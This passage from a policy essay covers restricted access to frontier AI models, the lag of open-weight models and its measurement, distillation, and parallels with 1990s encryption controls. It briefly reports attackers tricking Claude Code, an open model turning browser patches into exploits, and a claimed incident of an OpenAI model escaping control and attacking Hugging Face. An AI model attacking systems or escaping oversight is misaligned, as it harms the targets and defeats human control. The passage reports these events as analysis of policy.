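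What happened with Mythos Preview supports their worry about leaks. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that about 50 organizations had access at first, and that within weeks at least one unauthorized group gained access through one of Anthropic's vendors. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context applies less well to this model, because a working attack on an unpatched operating system is dangerous in a way that a marketing email is not.

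The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that limits can divert money and attention from repairing software. Maintainers already struggled to keep up with reported flaws, and a model that finds thousands more does not fix them. Yet the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but objects to making restriction the long-term plan.

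People who favor limits can reply that resilience takes time to build and that limiting access can provide that time. They also doubt that every danger resembles a software flaw. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. He presented this as a concern to test for before release.

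### Defenders outside the circle

A limit meant to help defenders also keeps the tool from most of them. Just Security names schools, hospitals and utilities, many of which run old systems that no longer get fixes, or can't afford good security. It expects some of them to move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access, which would make them safer but give those companies even more of the world's computing. European governments were also mostly left out, and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

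People without access to a restricted model can still benefit from the repairs others make with it. A hospital that never uses Mythos Preview benefits when someone else uses it to fix Linux or a web browser, provided the hospital installs the update, which organizations have often taken weeks or months to do. The hospital gets no such help with software that it wrote itself or set up badly, because nobody outside will look for those flaws. A limited release therefore protects widely shared software quite well but unusual local systems hardly at all. This is a good reason to give the makers of shared software access first and to widen access soon afterward.

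### Who gains from limits

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June essay would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Limits on open-weight models would indeed remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

Amodei denies that this is the aim. In his July statement, he said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He added that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

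Anthropic's conduct fits either reading of its motives. It gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, and it promised participants up to $100 million of free use. After that, it planned to charge them $125 per million output tokens, about four times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. By announcing the model, Anthropic also told every large company that it had something its competitors lacked. Knowing Anthropic's motives wouldn't show whether the danger is real, so the British test is more useful than anything either side says about them.

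In *An open letter to Dario*, AI infrastructure engineer Jake Gold (2026) asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Companies could still keep research models private. Gold argues that the law would slow development more than Amodei's own plan and require Anthropic to make a real sacrifice. But it would also make any dangerous release permanent, and a company could avoid the law by using its best model only internally, which would give people inside AI companies an even larger advantage over everyone else.

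### How long a delay helps

A simple calculation can separate the case for a short delay from the case for lasting exclusion. Suppose a new AI model could find 1,000 serious flaws, and every h months defenders repair half of the flaws that remain. If attackers get the same capability after T months, they will find 1,000 × (1/2)^(T/h) flaws still unrepaired.

| Time to repair half | No delay | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
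| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1,000 | 354 | 125 | 16 |
| 4 months | 1,000 | 595 | 354 | 125 |
| 12 months | 1,000 | 841 | 707 | 500 |
| 36 months | 1,000 | 944 | 891 | 794 |

When repairs are fast, a six-month delay removes most of the danger and another six months adds little. Even a year's delay achieves little when repairs are slow. Only the ratio of the delay (T) to the repair time (h) matters, so doubling the speed of repair does as much good as doubling the delay. Supporters of resilience want to reduce h, supporters of limits want to increase T, and a government can do both.

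The model leaves out that programmers keep writing new flaws, that later AI models find flaws earlier ones missed, and that some old machines never get repairs. These are reasons to repeat a short delay when a new AI model is much better at finding flaws, but not to keep any one model from the public forever. Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted its users to have models as capable as Mythos Preview, once it had better safeguards.

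Permanently excluding the public from the most capable models can be justified only by dangers where defense stays slow, as Amodei fears for biology. Even then, a company can offer everyone a closed model that blocks dangerous answers, so the public need not lose the whole model. Such blocks can fail, as the attackers who tricked Claude Code in 2025 showed. The argument is stronger against publishing a model's weights, because once they are public the developer can't enforce its blocks or withdraw the model.

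But a lasting limit on possession works only if every developer able to build such a model follows it, in China as well as the United States. Amodei accepts this and says safety testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since preventing them is in its interest too.

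## How far freely downloadable models trail the best ones

If a rule to keep weights private applied only to American companies, the public would lack access to a capability only until a developer elsewhere matched it and released the model's weights. In 2026, estimates of this delay ranged from about two to ten months. Some estimates for the same model differ by a factor of four, mostly because the researchers used different tests.

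### Working out the lag for one model

Researchers measure lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on some test, then calculating the time between the two releases. The programmer yaroslavvb did this in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) for every open-weight model that beat all earlier ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

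GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, was the first closed model to reach that level. The lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

GLM-5.2 was still nine points behind the best closed model that June. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 a week earlier, and it scored 60. The gap was that large because closed models had improved a great deal since March.

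The lag is also backward-looking, since it gives the age of the closed model that GLM-5.2 had matched. Nobody could know in June how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by 1 September an open-weight model was within two points of Fable 5 on a slightly updated version of the index. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, but it took these scores from Artificial Analysis.

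### How eight points became four months

Epoch AI has produced the most widely used estimates. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or eight points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

These two figures look inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, eight points should take almost seven months (8 ÷ 14 of a year).

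The difference comes mainly from a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up with the closed model.

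Four months of progress is worth 4.7 points, so under the rule an open-weight model can in effect count as caught up while it is still about three points behind. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. That is equivalent to seven points, within the range of 7 to 11 that Epoch AI gives for the gap. Six months is therefore the fairer figure to compare with estimates made by simply subtracting dates.

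Measuring the lag in months can mislead. Before September 2024 the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a 7-point gap amounted to a lag of 14 months. At 14 points a year, the same gap amounts to 6 months. The lag can therefore shrink just because closed models are improving faster, even if the difference in ability stays the same.

### One model, several answers

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model and the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two months.

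CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It calculates a model's chance of solving a task as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)) and reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

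Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models only on hacking. The table compares these results with yaroslavvb's. The last row gives the gap between release dates in Epoch AI's list of scores, without the generous rule. Each cell also names the closed model that the open-weight model matched.

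| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| British tests, short hacking tasks | 5 months (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| British tests, simulated network attack | Over 7 months (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Just under 7 months (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| US government tests, all subjects | 8 months (GPT-5) | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
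| Epoch Capabilities Index | 8.5 months (GPT-5) | 6.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |

CAISI is a US government agency that ranked American models ahead, which is a reason for some suspicion. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and scores from Epoch AI, an independent organization, lead to nearly the same conclusion.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether the developer could have seen the test beforehand. A developer can train a model on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by failing to remove them from the training text, or on practice tasks written to closely resemble them. On a public set of contest mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

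A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern on a larger scale. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

Private tests may exaggerate the lag a little. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of the supposedly private tests. Neither problem explains CAISI's result on its own test, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled and confirmed that the model matched DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark.

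The private figure is probably closer to what users experience, because no model has been trained on their own material, such as the guesthouse owner's emails. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work.

Estimates of the lag also depend on when it is measured. An open-weight model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Yaroslavvb measures the lag on release day, while Epoch AI averages it over the whole period, including the time between releases.

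### The lag in hacking

The case for limiting access relies heavily on the risk of hacking, so the lag in hacking ability matters more than the lag in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the hacking lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

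AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adjust its setup to get their best performance. It also warns that the results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 got only to step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 real browser flaws, it never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so for about 20 of them.

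Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag much further behind the best closed models in succeeding at a task regularly than in succeeding at it once. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

A lag of this length gives defenders some time, but not much. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every four months, a four-month head start leaves 500 of 1,000 flaws open, and a seven-month head start leaves about 300. A model that trails the frontier can also do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

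### Why unreleased models make the estimates too low

All of these estimates count from when a closed model becomes available or when outsiders first test it, but the company that built the model has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

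If a developer holds a closed model for 114 days before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that release, the public can download the capability almost eight months after the company first had it. Developers of open-weight models also hold them back for testing, but Cloutier and colleagues suggest that they do so for less time.

Public rankings also understate the difference in ability on a given day, because they may not include the strongest model. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public test results and says its estimates may be too low as a result. CAISI did test Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on its private programming test in results published in July, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2.

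The release date is the right one to use when deciding whether to pay for a closed model or download an open one. The date when a company first had a working model is the right one for measuring how much more AI companies can do than the public, but outsiders rarely know it.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to pass the first closed model of each. By their count, the time has halved with each era, reaching 8.5 months for reasoning models and about five to six months for agents. They describe a cycle in which a closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. However, three eras make a short trend, and the researchers chose both the eras and the tests.

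Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test used. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if the trend continued. But across 18 separate benchmarks, Dborin found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no change over time.

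On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other evidence on whether the lag is changing is mixed. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking, while the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag across those tests had grown since January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came unusually close to the frontier. Single releases also change the figures a lot. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months and about five points behind when Moonshot announced it in July. By October, the best closed models scored above 166, about nine points more than Kimi K3. The lag has stayed between roughly three and ten months for two years, and the evidence for a lasting trend in either direction is weak.

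Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete half the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can manage tasks longer by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open-weight one can manage a task of about seven hours, and either is more than enough for a guesthouse's emails.

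### What a person can run at home

Most of the models in these comparisons are far too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost less than $2,500 at the time. Epoch AI warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the real lag might be longer.

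Epoch AI's later scores allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 35 billion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits easily on the card. The model scored 145, a level first reached by a closed model, OpenAI's o3, almost exactly a year earlier. That puts the lag for home AI at about a year, the long end of the 2025 range. The score is uncertain by about three points either way, and better small models may have appeared since.

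The best open-weight models need much more memory. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Storing each weight in half a byte, a quarter of the usual two bytes, costs a little accuracy but saves a great deal of space:

- 2.8 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes
- 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 32 gigabytes per card = 43.75, so 44 cards

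At $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost $110,000, and they would draw about 25 kilowatts at full power. Both figures are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

Models like Kimi K3 use only some of their weights for each token, so a slower option is to keep the rest on a cheap drive until they are needed. If the model needs 50 billion weights per token (an assumed figure), at half a byte per weight, it has to read 25 gigabytes per token, which takes about 3.6 seconds on a fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second. A 600-token reply would take over half an hour, which is too slow for conversation but bearable for a job left running overnight.

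A person can store Kimi K3 cheaply, since the file fits on a 2-terabyte external drive, but can hardly run it at home. Most people who want it will rent time on someone else's machines, which lets them choose among competing hosts but makes them depend on an intermediary again. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI's paid service for developers had handled at the end of March.

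The largest open-weight models have been getting too big to run on home hardware. Meta's Llama 2, the strongest open-weight model in mid-2023, had 70 billion weights and could fit on two gaming graphics cards at half a byte per weight. The models people can run at home may therefore fall further behind the best ones, even if open-weight models as a whole do not.

### Better methods

Open-weight models keep up partly because training methods improve, so a later developer needs less compute to reach the same level. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that it cuts the compute required about sixfold each year.

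Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had usually estimated. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for the experiments that produce better methods.

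Developers with fewer chips can catch up cheaply if a good method becomes public, through a paper or an employee who changes jobs. If the method stays secret, the developer that found it pulls ahead, and its rivals cannot catch up just by adding chips. Kaplan's account implies that secrecy affects the lag more than a simple count of chips would suggest.

A rough calculation suggests that better methods explain only part of how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively by its own account, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 using 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 11 times fewer. If algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed sixfold a year, it would account for a factor of about 2.3 over that period. The remaining factor of nearly five could come from an overestimate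 for GPT-5, tuning for benchmarks, unusually good engineering, or learning directly from closed models.

Developers can also improve a finished model without repeating the expensive first stage of training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that every gain in GLM-5.3 came from post-training, the training that follows that first stage. The model came out only two months after GLM-5.2.

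### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

The quickest way to learn from a stronger model is distillation, which means training on its outputs. Those outputs include good answers that are hard to find from scratch, along with the written steps that lead to them.

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

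Accusations against particular models are harder to assess. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The suspicion about Opus 4.8 is doubtful because Anthropic released it only 19 days before GLM-5.2 came out. Z.ai could have used Opus 4.8's answers for some final training, but hardly for most of the model.

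Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. According to The Decoder, the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lend this some support. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a developer training on their answers would collect few good examples. But a developer that had simply paid less attention to hacking would get the same results.

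Sources disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, and it linked them to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a training text of 15 trillion. That is too little to supply most of a model's knowledge, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far less text and choose it carefully.

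The companies have responded in several ways:

- OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its models since it released the first of them in September 2024. It gave competition as one of its reasons.
- In 2025 it began asking organizations for identity documents before giving them access to some advanced models through its paid connection.
- Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based, in September 2025.
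- Anthropic also looks for patterns of questions that suggest distillation, bans the accounts, and shares what it learns with other developers.

These measures make distillation harder but probably can't end it, because a banned customer can open new accounts or buy access through a reseller. Because of them, honest users also see less of how a model reached its answer and may have to show a passport to use it.

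Nobody can distill a model, meaning train another model on its answers, without access to it. If developers release their best models later, or only to vetted customers, distillers will have to learn from older ones, and open-weight models should fall further behind. The lag would also grow if the developers of open-weight models stopped publishing their weights. Alibaba has already kept the weights of some of its strongest models private, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

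The short lag depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. By Raschka's figures, someone who could use Amazon's Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro would be almost six months behind the frontier instead of three. A US ban on Chinese open-weight models could therefore roughly double the lag for Americans who obeyed it, unless another American developer released a better open-weight model.

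## Whether governments can restrict models once they are published

A ban on Chinese models would have an effect only to the extent that people obeyed it or the government could enforce it. For most of the 1990s, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption with export controls and a chip of its own design, and in 2000 it largely gave up. That effort is a closer precedent for open-weight models than most of internet history, because an encryption program, like a published model, was a file that anyone could copy.

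### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and anyone without the key has to guess it. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. In 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long such a machine would take to try every key.

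| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The US government kept encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, because the police wanted to understand the calls they tapped and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading the foreign communications it intercepted. Exporters needed a license, which from 1992 companies could easily get for encryption with 40-bit keys but seldom for much longer keys. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

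In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email on a home computer. From 1992 it used 128-bit keys. A Senate bill had urged communications companies to ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages, and Zimmermann wanted people to have PGP before any such law passed. Friends posted the program online, and people abroad soon had copies.

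Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version to make a copy that had left the United States legally.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt phone calls with 80-bit keys. Each chip also had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, locked with the permanent one. Police with legal authority to tap the line could collect both halves of the permanent key and unlock the call's key. The receiving chip would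 not work unless the block passed a check.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that this check was only 16 bits long. A user could feed the chip random blocks until one passed, which would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on the device Blaze tested. The message would then be strongly encrypted, but the block would give the police nothing useful. The delay was long for a phone call but acceptable for sending a file. The flaw embarrassed the government, but a worse problem was that hardly anyone outside the government wanted to buy the chip. Foreign customers in particular had no reason to choose a phone whose keys the US government held.

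Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules themselves. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995 with EFF's help, arguing that code is speech and that the government could not require permission to publish it. A district judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel. They reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules let officials refuse a license without clear standards or prompt court review.

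*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling stands.

The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption in two steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to a Commerce Department list with looser rules. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the government let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single review, and let people post public encryption source code online if they notified the government.

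In the meantime, the controls probably gave the NSA several more years of readable traffic, because Netscape gave most foreign customers a browser with 40-bit keys and few people anywhere encrypted their email. They also did lasting damage, because many web servers went on accepting the weak export keys long after anyone needed them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use those keys.

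Free copying, foreign suppliers and business demand did most to defeat the controls. All three also apply to open-weight models, though each in a slightly different way.

### Copying a model and running it

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can now get every copy back. The weights are 1,400 gigabytes, while PGP fit on a floppy disk, but almost anyone can still download them. It takes about 31 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

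PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts the cost of hardware for running the most capable open models at full capacity in the millions of dollars. Most people who want such a model therefore rent it from a hosting company, and a government can give orders to hosting companies. The comparison with PGP holds almost completely for a model that fits on one gaming graphics card.

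Encryption also stays useful longer than an AI model does. A message encrypted with a good 128-bit cipher in 1998 is still safe today from anyone trying to guess the key. A downloaded model keeps working too, but it falls further behind with every new release. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2026) argues that this gives suppliers their power, because countries come to depend on the next release, which they don't yet have. A government that wants to keep the public well behind the frontier therefore needs to stop new releases, but it doesn't need to recall old models. However, old models remain useful to criminals for as long as their victims run old software.

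Making a new model is also much harder than writing a new encryption program. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, whereas training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A gaming card doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 1,800 years to do that many. Ten thousand cards could in theory finish in about two months, as Howard hoped volunteers might, but only if moving data between them took no time. In practice, developers need data centers, which are large and easy to find, so governments have a way to limit AI that they never had with encryption.

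The refusals that developers train into a published model are roughly equivalent to the Clipper chip, because both are controls that users can get around, built into something they own.

### Suppliers in other countries

By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American export controls could not stop foreigners from buying encryption elsewhere, and mainly cost American companies sales.

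Strong open-weight models have far fewer suppliers. A few Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones, and the best American one in early December, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the frontier by about twice as long as Moonshot's best did. France's Mistral also publishes models. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing, people could still download Chinese models. If China stopped its developers as well, it would be hard to find developers in 33 other countries to replace them.

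In the 1990s the US government tried to keep encryption from leaving the country, which meant policing a modest number of American software companies. The 2026 proposals mostly aim to keep Chinese models out, so the government would have to police everyone in the United States who might use one.

Foreign governments are easier to pressure than individual users, because their projects are public. Sharma recounts that Malaysia announced a national AI service in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. A Malaysian programmer is harder to pressure because he or she can download the same model without announcing it.

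### The companies that want open models

Businesses turned against the encryption controls because online shops had to protect their customers' card numbers. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by Netscape's export browser. It took eight days. After that, 40-bit software was hard to sell to banks. Almost no large American company benefited from weak encryption, so the industry was nearly united against the controls.

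After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, reports spread that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese models. Almost 200 companies in the newly formed Little Tech Association, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the email company Proton, sent letters to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. The companies warned that losing these models could cripple the next generation of American startups, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

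Days later, on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led a second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, and no "premature restrictions". They wanted lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal separately with unlawful copying.

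Fortune (2026) points out that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. Defending open models in general is easier than defending American dependence on Chinese ones. The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out, and hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together AI, which also signed, depend on open models for their business.

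OpenAI and Google joined within a day, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry rallies around open models*, and more than 230 organizations eventually supported the three leaders. Anthropic was the only big model developer to decline, although Amodei said it had never sought a ban. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing because they keep their best models closed.

The number of American businesses that use Chinese models is uncertain, but both supporters and opponents of restrictions describe it as large. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. American companies on OpenRouter sent more than 30% of their weekly usage to Chinese open models between February and July, with a peak of 46%. OpenRouter's users are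 comparing models, so these figures overstate the share among businesses generally. The Office of Senator Cotton, which wants restrictions, cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models.

An analyst at OpenRouter told the newspaper that Chinese models were 60% to 80% cheaper than leading American ones. That is a strong reason to use them, but most startups could switch to another model and pay more, whereas a bank had to have encryption stronger than 40-bit keys. One founder's claim that restrictions would instantly bankrupt "hundreds of U.S. companies" is therefore hard to believe, although some companies with thin margins probably would fail.

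Security teams have a good reason to keep an open model if their closed one will not examine attack code. Science and Technology Daily reports that the model repository Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to fight off an attack by an OpenAI model that had escaped control. It also reports that American companies restrict the use of their closed models for cyber defense.

Most of this demand is for cheap models that companies can alter, whoever makes them. If an American developer published an equally good and cheap model, much of the opposition to a ban on Chinese models would probably disappear.

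### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein's argument applies only in part to model weights. The judges who sided with him stressed that people read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads 2.8 trillion weights that way. Someone could answer that publishing weights lets researchers study and discuss them, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. The panel's objection to officials having unlimited discretion would then be much weaker.

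Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful. A president who acted alone would also have to contend with the exemption for "informational materials" in the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has settled whether model weights qualify.

Congress has more room to restrict published models. In 2024 it barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The Court relied on the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. A Chinese model on an American server doesn't have to send any data to China, so the government would have to give a different reason for restricting it, such as hidden flaws in the model.

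### Where a restriction could act

A ban on open-weight models could mean several different laws, so Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The table compares five places where a government could act.

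| Where the law acts | What it could stop | What it would miss |
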